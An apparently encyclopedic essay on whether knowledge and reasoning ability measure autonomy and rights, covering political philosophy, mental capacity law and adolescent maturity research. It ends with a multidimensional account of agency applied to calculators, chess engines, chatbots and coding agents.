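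One way to answer him is to ask what the threshold is for. A swimming pool might let people into the deep end only if they can swim fifty metres. An Olympic champion can swim much further, but she has no greater right to use the deep end, because the rule exists to prevent drowning and fifty metres is enough for that. If the right to run one's own life exists so that each person can have a life of her own, it may require only the ability to manage one well enough. On that view, a neighbour who would manage my life better than I do is worth asking for advice, but her skill gives her no right to run it.

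This answer depends on a claim about what the right is for, and Arneson could dispute that claim. If the right were meant to make people's lives go as well as possible, the neighbour's skill would be a reason to let her decide. He is therefore correct that the scale of abilities doesn't supply the threshold, and the reason for having one has to come from somewhere else, as it does at the pool.

Christiano (2014) considers two options and is not fully satisfied with either. The first is to accept that more rational people have a higher status in one respect while remaining equal in another. The second is to treat differences above the threshold like differences in talent, which call for some redistribution but don't affect anyone's status. He leans slightly towards the second. Under that option, less able people may have a claim to extra help instead of losing some of their rights, which reverses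 the argument's practical implication.

Liam Shields uses a threshold in a similar way. According to Mills (2017), in *On the Limits of the Principle of Sufficient Autonomy*, Shields thinks justice requires that every citizen actually become well informed, able to give reasons for her views, and willing to discuss them with others. On this view, someone who falls short has a complaint against her society. Mills objects that the list leaves out threats to autonomy that no other person causes, such as self-deception. But he shares Shields's doubt that we have a measure of autonomy fine enough to compare people at every level. If we don't, no government could grade people's rights by their autonomy.

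Arneson thinks most people's belief in equality doesn't rest only on such doubts about whether we can measure people accurately and without prejudice. We often have little doubt that someone with advanced dementia reasons less well than her doctor, but we still think the law should protect her as fully as it protects him.

### Declining to look

The philosopher Ian Carter gives a moral reason to ignore differences in capacity above the threshold. He argues that once we know someone has the basic capacities of an agent, we respect her by not assessing how much more capable she is. He calls this opacity respect, because it means treating the person as if we couldn't see inside her. A polling clerk shows this respect when he checks a voter's name against his list and hands her a ballot without asking how she reached her decision.

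*Basic Equality Revisited* (Carter 2021) accepts that people differ in ability, but argues that a person's political status should depend on her being within the range and not directly on where in the range she is. This goes further than Rawls's circle, which shows only how a status could work that way.

People assess one another all the time, however, and opacity respect would be absurd if it stopped a school from marking essays or a hospital from turning down a clumsy surgeon. *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (Carter 2019) considers an account on which individuals must avoid assessing one another's *basic* capacities as agents, while the state must also avoid assessing some that aren't basic. On this account, the cannery owner could test whether Marta can use a spreadsheet but shouldn't grade her fitness to make decisions about her own life.

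Still, we can't use opacity respect to set the threshold, because someone has to look at a person's capacities to find out whether she has reached it. Opacity respect also has to cover cases where a person's capacities are already known. Suppose a man publishes his excellent results on a test of practical reasoning and demands a second vote. Carter can say that the government should ignore the results, much as a court may refuse to hear a confession that the police obtained illegally, because knowing something about a person doesn't by itself make it a proper ground for deciding her rights. That seems right, but it assumes that equal status is worth protecting, which is what Arneson wanted explained.

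### Who may overrule whom?

In 1979 the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked what entitles people of average intelligence to restrict the liberties of people with mild intellectual disabilities for their own good. He distinguished two conceptions of competence. On the relative conception, a person is incompetent if she is much less able than others. On the threshold conception, she is incompetent if she cannot manage ordinary life, however able others are.

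Suppose three people score 60, 100 and 140 on a test of the relevant abilities. On the relative conception, if a gap of 40 points allows the second person to overrule the first, it also allows the third to overrule the second. Average people who accept paternalism towards the less able would then have to accept it from the exceptionally able. On the threshold conception, if managing ordinary life takes a score of 70, the second and third people are both competent, so neither may overrule the other despite the 40-point gap.

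Under the threshold conception, how much ability a person needs depends on how difficult other people have made ordinary life, so it may not give average people what they want. Hanson's *Future Incompetence* (2009) quotes a later chapter in which Wikler observes that people with mild intellectual disabilities may manage well on certain farms but become incompetent when they move to the city. He then imagines that some people enhance their intelligence and arrange society to suit themselves, with contracts and machines that only they can understand. An IQ of 100 might then no longer be enough, and Wikler concludes that the enhanced would be entitled to take away our rights for our own protection.

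*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) resists this conclusion on classical liberal grounds, and defends the civil liberties of people with ordinary minds against an enhanced majority. Wikler's own example also gives a reason to resist it. If the majority replaces one-page contracts with thousand-page ones, and then stops people from signing contracts because they can't follow them, it has created the incompetence it wants to protect them from, when it could have kept a short version. Wikler denies that anyone has a natural right against every arrangement that disadvantages less talented people, and he may be right, but that doesn't justify a harm the majority could easily have avoided.

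Hanson regards the example as a test for paternalists, who should ask whether they would accept the same treatment from much cleverer people in the future. Anyone who wouldn't should at least check that their paternalism doesn't depend on the relative conception.

### Would greater minds matter more?

Wikler asks who may make decisions. Even if the enhanced left our decisions to us, they might claim that their lives matter more than ours. In *Autonomy and Enhancement*, Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) argue that many accounts of autonomy include reasoning ability, so improving people's reasoning could make them more autonomous. If it did, and the third premise were true, the enhanced would have more rights than we do.

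Allen Buchanan argues in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that enhanced people wouldn't have a higher moral status than ours because of their greater capacities. Moral status, in this debate, determines how much protection others owe a being for its own sake. Buchanan thinks a person's status depends on meeting a threshold, roughly the ability to respond to reasons and to answer to others for what one does. Enhanced people might do this far better than we can, but we also meet the threshold.

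Most people already believe in different levels of moral status. They think it permissible to kill a pig to save a person's life, but not to kill one person to save another. If pigs and persons are on different levels, there could be a third, higher level whose members might be permitted to kill one of us to save one of themselves. Buchanan doubts that anyone has described a capacity that would put a being on this third level, rather than give it more of what persons already have. Nicholas Agar replies that we should expect to be unable to describe such a capacity, since a pig can't conceive of what makes persons special either.

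Agar's reply shows that a higher level is possible, but gives no reason to believe that any particular being would be on it. Our beliefs about people with severe cognitive disabilities also count against sorting beings by ability. *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) explains that philosophers who write about animals have often treated it as settled that these people are as inviolable as anyone else. If they are, then having much less ability than others doesn't make it easier to justify sacrificing someone, and this would also apply to us if enhanced people had much more ability than we do.

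### More votes for people who know more

John Stuart Mill thought that everyone's voice should count in politics but that some should count for more. In 1859 he suggested giving an unskilled labourer one vote, a skilled labourer two, a foreman three, a farmer or manufacturer three or four, and a lawyer or doctor five or six. Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, he defended plural voting at greater length. He rejected wealth as a basis for extra votes because he wanted to reward intelligence, and he used occupation as a sign of it. He also wanted examinations that would let a poor man earn the same votes.

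Suppose a town has 700 unskilled labourers with one vote each, 200 skilled labourers with two, and 50 professionals with six. The professionals are about 5 per cent of the voters and have 300 of the 1,400 votes, or about 21 per cent. Mill insisted that the educated must never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else, and in this town they don't. (Britain had a faint version of his scheme until 1948, when Parliament abolished the second vote that many university graduates could cast for a university seat.)

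Occupation is a poor sign of judgement. The owner of the cannery would have three or four votes as a manufacturer, and Marta would probably have fewer, although she was right in 48 of their 50 disagreements. An examination might do better, but it would have to test what matters for voting, and people disagree about that as much as they do about politics.

Jason Brennan defends rule by the knowledgeable, or epistocracy, in *Against Democracy* (2016). He compares an electorate to a jury. If the jurors at a murder trial slept through the evidence and convicted the defendant because they disliked his face, it would be unjust to punish him. Brennan thinks that voters also impose serious decisions on other people, and that those people have a right to competent decision-makers. Many voters know very little about the issues, so he suggests trying alternatives such as a test for voters, extra votes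 for those who do well, or a council of well-informed citizens with a veto.

A political form of the epistemic measure claim holds that knowledge determines how much power a person should have. It doesn't follow from the argument for unequal rights, and Rawls's circle doesn't refute it. Mill pointed out that a vote is power over others. Someone could think that a surgeon and a bricklayer have the same right to run their own lives, and still think that only the surgeon should operate on someone else's heart.

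David Estlund replies in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better doesn't make anyone the boss. A dinner guest who is a professional chef may know what is wrong with your sauce, but she isn't entitled to push you away from the stove. Estlund holds that political power needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. He adds that a well-educated electorate might have biases that outweigh what it knows. The lawyers and doctors Mill wanted to give six votes each were nearly all prosperous men, and prosperous men weren't the best judges of how to treat factory girls. We could adjust for the biases we know about, but there may be others we haven't noticed.

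Brennan answers that he claims only that incompetent people have no right to impose their decisions on others, not that experts have authority. But taking votes away from some people gives more power to the rest. If 60 of 100 voters fail a test, each of the remaining 40 goes from 1 per cent of the votes to 2.5 per cent. They now decide for the 60 as well as for themselves, and they need some entitlement to do that. Brennan can fairly point out that existing democracies do the same to sixteen-year-olds, some of whom know more about politics than their parents. But those sixteen-year-olds only have to wait to get the vote, while a person who keeps failing the test may never get it.

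Estlund's distinction also applies to Wikler's enhanced majority. Even if knowledge did determine how much agency or autonomy people have, it wouldn't follow that people with more agency or autonomy have the right to govern people with less. The enhanced majority might be right about what is good for everyone else and still have to persuade them.

### Autonomy as a kind of licence

Joel Anderson compares being autonomous to being able to drive, in that other people have to recognise both. A racing driver and a man who barely passed his test have the same right to use the road. Society chooses the pass mark and the minimum age (sixteen in much of the United States, seventeen in Britain), because driving skill doesn't determine exactly where either should be. It chooses standards that keep the roads reasonably safe without stranding too many people at home, and it can change them if they work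 badly.

*Regimes of Autonomy* distinguishes neoliberal, solidaristic and perfectionist regimes, which differ in what they require for a person to count as autonomous and in how they treat a person who does. For example, one society might count a seventy-year-old man who never saved for retirement as autonomous because he understood his choices, and leave him to live with the consequences. Another might hold that hardly anyone plans well for a time forty years away, and pay him a pension anyway. Anderson thinks we can't say which society is right about autonomy without asking which arrangement is better as a whole in its circumstances.

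This gives Arneson much of what he asked for. People can justify drawing a line at a particular point for a certain purpose, even though the scale itself doesn't supply the justification. This also explains why the same woman might count as competent to marry but not to manage a large inheritance.

But a society can choose its thresholds for bad reasons. Until 1965, officials in the American South used literacy tests to stop black citizens from voting, and often decided for themselves who had passed. Anderson can condemn this as part of an unjust regime. In other cases, though, we also want to say that the regime is wrong about the people it excludes. In England before the Married Women's Property Acts, a woman who ran her own shop could lose control of its stock and takings when she married. She lost her standing to manage her own affairs, though she was still just as capable of managing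 them.

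## How capacity to decide is assessed in patients and adolescents

In most countries, an adult may refuse a life-saving operation if she has the capacity to decide about it. If her doctors doubt her capacity, they ask her questions, mostly about what she understands. Few other practices come so close to treating the epistemic measure claim as true. Doctors usually use a threshold of the kind Wikler described and apply it to each decision separately.

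### Four abilities

The psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum built tests of four abilities that American courts look for when they judge a patient's competence. Suppose a doctor tells a man that he has schizophrenia and recommends a drug. The man shows *understanding* if he can explain in his own words what the doctor said. He shows *appreciation* if he accepts that it applies to him and that the drug might help. If he repeats everything correctly but insists that the hospital has mixed up his notes with another patient's, he shows understanding but not appreciation. He shows *reasoning* if he can compare the drug with the alternatives and work out how each would affect his life. He also has to be able to *express a choice*.

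The first three abilities are largely epistemic, and appreciation is partly knowledge of oneself. Expressing a choice is different, because someone may understand every option and still be unable to settle on one.

Grisso and Appelbaum (1995), in *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, tested 75 hospital patients with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age, education and occupation. They tested understanding by reading out five paragraphs about an illness and its treatment and asking people to explain them. They tested reasoning by asking people to advise an imaginary patient and to solve small problems about preferences and probabilities. They tested appreciation by asking patients how far they agreed with statements about their own illness. If a patient said that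 treatment couldn't help him, the interviewer asked him to imagine that his reasons no longer applied, and he scored badly only if he still said it couldn't help.

Grisso and Appelbaum counted a score for understanding or reasoning as impaired if fewer than 5 per cent of any healthy group scored that low. For appreciation, which they couldn't test in people with no illness, they counted only extreme cases of denial as impaired.

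| Group | Impaired understanding | Impaired reasoning | Impaired appreciation | Impaired on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia (75) | 28.0% | 24.0% | 22.6% | 51.9% |
| Depression (92) | 5.4% | 7.6% | 11.9% | 23.9% |
| Heart disease (82) | 7.3% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 12.2% |
| Healthy (249) | 2.4% | 2.0% | not tested | 4.0% |

(The figures for heart disease can't all be right, since the three separate rates add up to less than 12.2 per cent.)

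Nearly half the patients with schizophrenia did adequately on every measure, so a diagnosis doesn't show that someone can't decide. But the study probably overestimates patients' capacity, because doctors asked the researchers not to approach some of the most disturbed.

These results also suggest that the capacity to decide doesn't have a single scale. In the schizophrenia group, 52 per cent of patients failed at least one test. If the tests were just easier and harder measures of the same capacity, patients who failed an easier test would also fail the harder ones, and the figure would be about 28 per cent. It is much closer to the 58 per cent or so expected if failing one test made no difference to a patient's chance of failing another. *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, which uses the same groups, likewise finds that each standard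 picks out different patients and that the standards don't run from lenient to strict. A court that considers only understanding could therefore declare a different set of patients incompetent from a court that considers only appreciation, even if the two sets were about the same size.

Patients also understood more when they heard the information again, one paragraph at a time. The average score in the schizophrenia group rose from 4.7 to 6.2 out of 10. Some of the gain may have come from simple repetition, but a low score can still be partly due to how the information was explained.

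Later research has mostly kept the four abilities. According to the systematic review *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, half of the 22 impaired patients in the 1995 depression group fell short in appreciation. Grisso and Appelbaum had found that depressed patients who saw no value in treatment usually thought they were too sick for anything to help, a mistake about themselves more than about medicine. In *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, 76 patients averaged 1.8 out of 2 for expressing a choice but only 0.7 for understanding benefits and risks, so a doctor who checked only for a firm answer would miss how little some of them understood.

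Paul Lepping and colleagues pooled the available studies in 2015 and estimated that 45 per cent of patients in psychiatric settings and 34 per cent in medical settings lacked the capacity to decide.

### Why the tests have no pass mark

Grisso and Appelbaum designed their original tests for research. For everyday use they developed the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, a shorter interview about the patient's own illness. The interviewer gives each answer 2 points if it is adequate, 1 if partly adequate and 0 if inadequate. According to *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, this produces separate scores for understanding (up to 6), appreciation (up to 4), reasoning (up to 8) and expressing a choice (up to 2). The manual gives neither a total score nor a threshold.

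Grisso and Appelbaum explained that no single cut-off score would work for every patient, because how much ability a patient needs depends on the illness, the available treatments and the probable consequences. Someone who scores 3 out of 6 for understanding may know enough to accept a flu jab but not enough to choose between two operations for cancer. The cut-offs in their own study show only which scores are rare among healthy people, and a patient with a rare score could still have enough ability to make the decision.

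Some researchers have set a pass mark anyway. CATIE, a large American trial of antipsychotic drugs, used a version of the interview for research volunteers. According to *Most schizophrenia patients able to consent*, people needed at least 16 points for understanding before the trial would assign them a drug. *Determining when impairment constitutes incapacity for informed consent in schizophrenia research* states that nobody knows how much impairment amounts to incapacity, then checks possible thresholds against experts' judgements. This is a sensible way to make decisions consistent, but the resulting threshold only summarises those judgements and can't show that they are correct.

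### The test in English law

Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, a person is unable to make a decision if she can't do any one of four things:

- understand the relevant information
- retain it
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision

The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice and of not choosing. A person who understands it only when someone explains it in simple language or with pictures still counts as understanding it, and she need not remember it for long. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call the test "functional" because it assesses how someone decides. Under the Act, a finding of incapacity also requires an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, and an unwise decision doesn't by itself show incapacity.

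In 1993, before the Act, the High Court considered the case of a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia who was detained in a secure hospital and wrongly believed that he had been a famous doctor. He had gangrene in his foot, and a surgeon gave him a 15 per cent chance of surviving without a below-knee amputation, but he refused the operation. The court found that he understood the information, believed it and had weighed it, so the surgeon couldn't operate without his consent. He survived with both legs, though that doesn't prove the court was right. The case shows that someone can be badly wrong about his own life and still know enough to make a particular decision.

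The English test mostly concerns what a patient knows and understands, but the requirement to "use or weigh" information is only partly about knowledge. In a 1997 case, a pregnant woman agreed to a caesarean because her baby was in a dangerous position. She wanted the operation and knew why she needed it, but each time the anaesthetist approached with a needle, she panicked and refused. The Court of Appeal held that her fear had made her temporarily unable to decide.

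If the woman knew as much during the panic as she had an hour earlier, she is a counterexample to the claim that knowledge is sufficient, like the addict who sees every reason to stop. The court suggested that such a phobia can stifle a person's belief in what she has heard, which would make her failure partly a lack of knowledge. Perhaps it does in some people, but the Act doesn't require us to find out, because someone who believes the information but can't use it also fails the test.

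### Should the threshold rise with the risk?

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, in *Deciding for Others* (1989), proposed that a patient should need more ability the more harm her choice is likely to do her. They saw every threshold as a compromise, because setting it too high overrules people who could have decided for themselves, and setting it too low leaves people to suffer for choices they weren't competent to make. The second mistake gets worse as the likely harm increases, so they would raise the threshold accordingly.

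Suppose a man with bacterial meningitis scores 4 out of 6 for understanding. Antibiotics will probably cure him, and he is likely to die without them. On Buchanan and Brock's proposal, accepting the antibiotics might require a score of 3 and refusing them a score of 5, so he would be competent to accept them but not to refuse them.

The philosopher Mark Wicclair objected to this asymmetry. To accept the antibiotics knowingly, the man has to understand what would happen without them, and he has to understand the same thing to refuse them. It is hard to see how he could be able to accept them but not to refuse them. The proposal could also let doctors judge competent any patient who agrees with them, which they already tend to do. Grisso and Appelbaum point out that doctors mostly question competence when a patient refuses. Only about 7 per cent of psychiatric inpatients refuse, so many patients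 with impaired abilities accept whatever the doctor suggests without anyone checking their competence.

The proposal is easier to defend if it concerns how sure we should be that a patient can decide. The interview is imprecise, so a man who scores 4 may be slightly more or less able than his score suggests. If wrongly judging him able to decide would lead to his death, it makes sense to want more evidence first. His ability then doesn't depend on his answer, though we will sometimes overrule people who were able to decide. English law doesn't officially allow even this, because it settles every question of capacity on the balance of probabilities. The test can still be harder to pass when the decision is grave, because there are often more consequences to understand. But some grave decisions are easy to understand, as when a diabetic learns that she will die without insulin.

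On either reading, a threshold that moves with the risk doesn't measure how autonomous somebody is. Two patients with the same abilities can fall on different sides of it because one has meningitis and the other has a cold.

### The UN committee's objection

The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a 2006 UN treaty, gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. In *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, concluded that functional tests like the English one violate it. The committee distinguishes legal capacity, the ability to hold and exercise rights and duties, from mental capacity, a person's skill at making decisions. It accepts that this skill varies between people and with their circumstances, but holds that people have legal capacity simply because they are human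 and that a lack of skill can never justify taking it away.

The committee objects that authorities discriminate against disabled people when they apply functional tests, and that they presume an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of another person's mind. It wants governments to provide support instead of declaring people incapable, such as information in plain language or a trusted friend who helps someone decide. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee says others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on what they think is best for her.

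The charge of discrimination has some force against the English Act. If two men refuse insulin for the same confused reason, a court can overrule only the one with an impairment of the mind or brain. The psychiatrist George Szmukler and others have proposed dropping any requirement of a diagnosis and applying one test of decision-making ability to everyone, in psychiatry and the rest of medicine. This would treat the two men alike, although people with intellectual disabilities would still fail the test more often than others. It would also change psychiatric law in England and Wales, which, as reformed by the Mental Health Act 2025, still lets doctors treat some detained patients against their will even if they are able to decide.

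The committee is right that assessors can misread people, but its own proposal also requires them to interpret what people want. Imagine a man who is delirious with pneumonia, pulls out his drip and says he is going home. Last week he told his wife that he wanted every available treatment. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues warned in 2015 that the committee's position could damage the health of people like him or even lead to their deaths. The committee could answer that last week's statement better reflects his will. That seems right, but somebody then has to explain why today's words count for less. The obvious explanation is that he doesn't understand what is happening to him, which is what functional tests are meant to assess.

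Governments haven't settled the dispute either. Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019 largely abolished guardianship for disabled adults. Ireland began phasing out wardship in 2023 but kept a functional test of capacity.

### Consent without capacity

Some people who lack the capacity to decide where to live are placed in care homes or supported flats that they aren't free to leave. In the *Cheshire West* case of 2014, the UK Supreme Court held that such a person is deprived of her liberty if she is also under continuous supervision and control, even if she seems content. The decision gave many more people a right to independent representatives and to a review by a court. Souresh and Cairns (2026) report in *A new era for detention in care* that requests for official authorisation rose from 13,700 in the year before the ruling to 332,455 in 2023/24.

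In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West* in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*. It held that depriving someone of liberty differs only in degree from restricting it, and that judges must weigh many factors, including how normal the person's surroundings are and whether she objects. It also held that a person who lacks the mental capacity to choose where she lives may still give "valid consent" to confinement. She needs only enough awareness of her living arrangements to know and communicate whether she is happy with them. If there is serious doubt about her feelings, nobody should infer that she consents.

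This threshold for knowledge is much lower than the Mental Capacity Act's, and it serves a different purpose. The Care Quality Commission's *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* (2026) says that the lower threshold doesn't apply to consent to care and treatment, for which the Act's requirements haven't changed. A woman may therefore lack the capacity to choose where she lives but still validly consent to staying there behind a locked door.

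Some awareness of one's situation isn't always enough for valid consent. Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* (2026) describes the case of a 25-year-old man with severe learning disabilities and autism who lived under constant supervision. He could express preferences and emotions, but the evidence didn't show that he understood his living arrangements well enough to give valid consent to them. The judge still ruled that he wasn't deprived of his liberty, because the restrictions protected him and his life was fairly normal for someone with his needs.

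The Justice Gap's *Supreme Court ruling ‘sets us back decades and removes safeguards…for disabled people’* reports that the charities Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society called the Supreme Court's decision "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". Crediting a person with the ability to consent usually gives her more power over her life, but under this decision it can take away her advocate and her chance to be heard in court. Berlin's contented slave also had no complaints, because his master had made sure of it. A resident's contentment is good evidence that nobody is coercing her, but weaker evidence when she depends for everything on the people who ask whether she is content.

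### Adolescents

English law presumes that adults have capacity, whereas a child under 16 has to show that she understands enough to consent to treatment. Even then, her refusal may be overruled. In 1992 the Court of Appeal allowed doctors to treat a 16-year-old girl with anorexia against her wishes, and held that a court could authorise such treatment even if she was competent. English teenagers can therefore consent to treatment before they can make a binding refusal, which is roughly what we would expect from Buchanan and Brock's proposal.

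The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child uses a graded rule. As quoted in *Observational research with adolescents*, it gives a child's views "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child". That weight can increase gradually, but the hospital must still either treat the child or not.

Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. They distinguished cognitive capacity, which underlies logical thinking, from psychosocial maturity, the ability to restrain oneself in emotional, exciting or risky situations. The project's tasks included the Stoplight game, in which players drive towards traffic lights and decide whether to risk going through, and a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. On average, cognitive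 capacity reached adult levels at about 16, while psychosocial maturity did so only after 18.

If autonomy includes self-restraint, these results count against the claim that epistemic capacity is sufficient for autonomy. Typical 17-year-olds in the study could reason about as well as adults but were worse at restraining themselves. A defender of the claim could reply that epistemic capacity also includes knowledge, and that a 17-year-old who reasons as well as her mother may know much less about illness, money or herself. To answer this, researchers would have to match teenagers and adults for knowledge as well as reasoning.

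The effect of the situation is harder to explain for someone who defends knowledge as the measure of autonomy. Icenogle and colleagues suggest that even young adults may decide immaturely when something excites or upsets them. If a 19-year-old drives carefully with her instructor and recklessly with three friends in the back, she knows the same things about cars both times. She may think about the dangers less when her friends are there, but then she is failing to use what she knows.

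The study was cross-sectional, meaning it compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they grew up. It therefore can't show how any one person develops. If three people's self-restraint jumped overnight from 2 to 8 out of 10, one at 15, one at 18 and one at 21, their average would rise in steps from 2 to 4 to 6 to 8, though none of them would ever score 4 or 6. A smooth curve of averages could hide sudden changes like these, or a minority who learn restraint before they reason well. The 30-year-olds also grew up in a different decade from the 10-year-olds, so some of the difference between them may come from schooling or upbringing.

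Studies that follow the same people over time are often much smaller. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* tested 141 children three times between the ages of 11 and 18, and notes that researchers still disagree about how cognition normally develops in adolescence. *Psychosocial maturity and institutional confinement from ages 15–22* separates temperance, responsibility and perspective, because time in custody may hold back some of these more than others. If it does, a young person's self-restraint depends on what happens to her as well as on her age.

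Icenogle and colleagues propose a lower age limit for decisions that depend mostly on reasoning and a higher one for those that depend mostly on self-restraint. Voting fits the first group fairly well, since people usually have weeks to think about it. Refusing treatment could fall into either group, depending on the circumstances. A 16-year-old who turns down a third round of chemotherapy after a month of talking to her doctors and parents is making the kind of decision that people her age seem to make about as well as adults. If she refuses a blood transfusion in an emergency department while frightened and in pain, her reasoning ability is the same, but we can be much less sure that she can use it.

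## Describing AI systems by several dimensions of agency

Grisso and Appelbaum's interview gives a patient separate scores but no total. Several philosophers and computer scientists similarly describe AI systems with an agency profile, which lists a system's level on each of several dimensions of agency. Their notion of agency is broader than the standard conception, so a program can have some agency without acting for reasons. They use "autonomy" roughly as engineers do.

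### Five dimensions and their levels

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality.

A system is minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many situations and keeps to them when something disturbs it. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Dung says that a system has a goal if assuming it has that goal helps us predict, understand or control what it does. A bacterium passes this test because it reliably avoids harmful substances. A chess engine also passes, since we can often predict its moves by assuming it wants to capture the queen. A pocket calculator fails because assuming it wants to get sums right doesn't help us predict anything.

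A highly goal-directed system represents how good various outcomes are and, separately, which actions lead to them. It then chooses the action with the highest expected value. A system that has only learned which actions tend to be rewarded acts from habit. Psychologists can tell the two apart in rats by training a rat to press a lever for food, then making the food unappealing, for example by making the rat ill after eating it. A rat that immediately presses less was pressing to get the food, while one that carries on as before was pressing from habit.

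A system is minimally autonomous if it can start acting without somebody setting it off. Animals and computer-controlled video game characters can do this. A television can't, and Dung thinks that ChatGPT can't either, since it does nothing until someone sends it a prompt. A highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in, as a cat does when it acquires new preferences. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which reviews 21 works on AI agents, notes that many of them take this idea from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The idea implies that the source of a system's knowledge matters as well as the amount. If two chess engines know the same openings, the one that discovered them by playing is more autonomous than the one whose programmers typed them in.

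Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without relying on someone else as an intermediary. A system has no efficacy if a person has to act on its output. It has low efficacy if it acts by itself under a person's supervision, or acts only in a virtual world. It has high efficacy if it can successfully act on the physical world without help or monitoring. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, have less agency in this respect, although they score high on every other dimension.

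Planning requires a system to have learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because of what they make possible later. Behaviour that evolution or a programmer has hard-wired doesn't count. Scrub jays, which hide food for future meals, plan at the minimal level. The further ahead a system can make coherent plans, the higher it scores.

Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons, so it is the dimension closest to the standard conception of agency. Dung thinks a system has intentionality if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. By beliefs he means states that carry information, combine with one another and with different desires, and change in response to evidence. This reflection is the highest level of intentionality, and he leaves open whether a system could act for reasons without it. His examples are humans and perhaps some intelligent animals.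 None of the five dimensions requires consciousness.

Dung holds that a system with no goal-directedness scores zero on the other four dimensions too, because real independence requires having goals. A robot that chose every movement at random would therefore score zero, even if it started itself and knocked things over. Once a system has some goal-directedness, he thinks the other four dimensions can vary independently.

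### A calculator, a chess engine, a chatbot and a coding agent

The table applies these definitions to four systems. The language model only answers questions in a chat window. The coding agent is a language model that can also read and edit a program's files, run tests, and try again if a test fails. Dung discusses the calculator, the chess engine's minimal goal-directedness, and the goals, autonomy and efficacy of language models without tools. The remaining entries apply his definitions, and some are open to dispute.

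| Dimension | Pocket calculator | Chess engine | Language model answering questions | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | None: crediting it with a goal predicts nothing | High (disputed): it works out where moves lead and rates the results | Minimal (disputed): we can predict it by supposing that it aims at accurate text | At least minimal, perhaps high (disputed): it tries another fix when a test fails |
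| Autonomy | None: someone has to press the keys | None (disputed): it needs someone to start a game | None: it needs a prompt | Minimal (disputed): it can work for a long time after one instruction |
| Efficacy | None: a person has to use the result | Low: it makes its own moves, but on a virtual board | None: a person has to act on the answer | Low or high (disputed): it changes working software itself |
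| Planning | None: it has learned nothing about what leads to what | None or more (disputed): this depends on whether it learned how to judge positions | Minimal (disputed): it can arrange an answer in steps, but may only be copying how people do this | More than minimal: it chooses early steps for the sake of later ones |
| Intentionality | None: it has no beliefs | None: it can't reflect on why it makes a move | Disputed: it can state and revise reasons, but they may not explain its answers | Disputed: the same doubt applies to the reasons it gives for its edits |

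Chess engines are hard to rate on some of these dimensions. Dung uses them as an example of minimal goal-directedness, but most engines calculate which positions their moves lead to and how good those positions are, which seems to meet his definition of high goal-directedness. On planning, an engine whose programmers set the value of a queen would score zero, even if it searched twenty moves ahead. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, would score higher. It is odd to say that the first engine can't plan at all. Dung wants planning to involve some flexibility, but he already gives credit for learning under autonomy.

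He suggests accurate text prediction as the goal of language models. This fits a model trained only to continue texts. But developers usually train chatbots further to give helpful answers, and we can often predict a chatbot better by supposing that it is trying to answer the question.

Dung wrote when people mostly used language models through a chat window, and he judged the efficacy only of unaugmented models. A coding agent can carry out its suggestions itself, and its operator can set it to start whenever a customer reports a bug, without anyone prompting it. Someone has to set this up, but that doesn't rule out minimal autonomy, since video game characters count as minimally autonomous even though someone has to switch on the game.

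AI systems' memory has changed too. Dung argued that a chatbot can't plan far ahead if it can't carry anything over from one conversation to the next. A coding agent can save notes in a file and read them in a later session. Experiments are needed to determine how reliably such agents complete long tasks.

The coding agent's efficacy is in dispute because it acts only on computers, like the video-game characters whose efficacy Dung rates as low. But if it edits a hospital's payroll program, a mistake could leave nurses unpaid. Its effects therefore matter far more than a game character's.

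It is harder to settle whether the agent is highly goal-directed. Suppose you tell it halfway through a job that the customer no longer wants the feature, and it stops. It may have stopped because the feature is no longer wanted, much as a rat stops pressing a lever for food it has come to dislike, or only because developers trained it to do what people tell it.

### Which dimensions are epistemic?

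Minimal goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy require no knowledge, and even a bacterium has all three. Knowledge matters more at higher levels, because a highly goal-directed system has to represent what its actions lead to and a highly autonomous one has to learn. Even minimal planning requires knowledge. Intentionality requires beliefs and some knowledge of one's own reasons, though acting on those reasons takes more than knowledge.

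Efficacy isn't a matter of knowledge at any level, although knowledge usually helps a system succeed. Fitting a locked-in patient's wheelchair with a camera that lets her steer with her eyes increases her efficacy, even though she learns hardly anything new.

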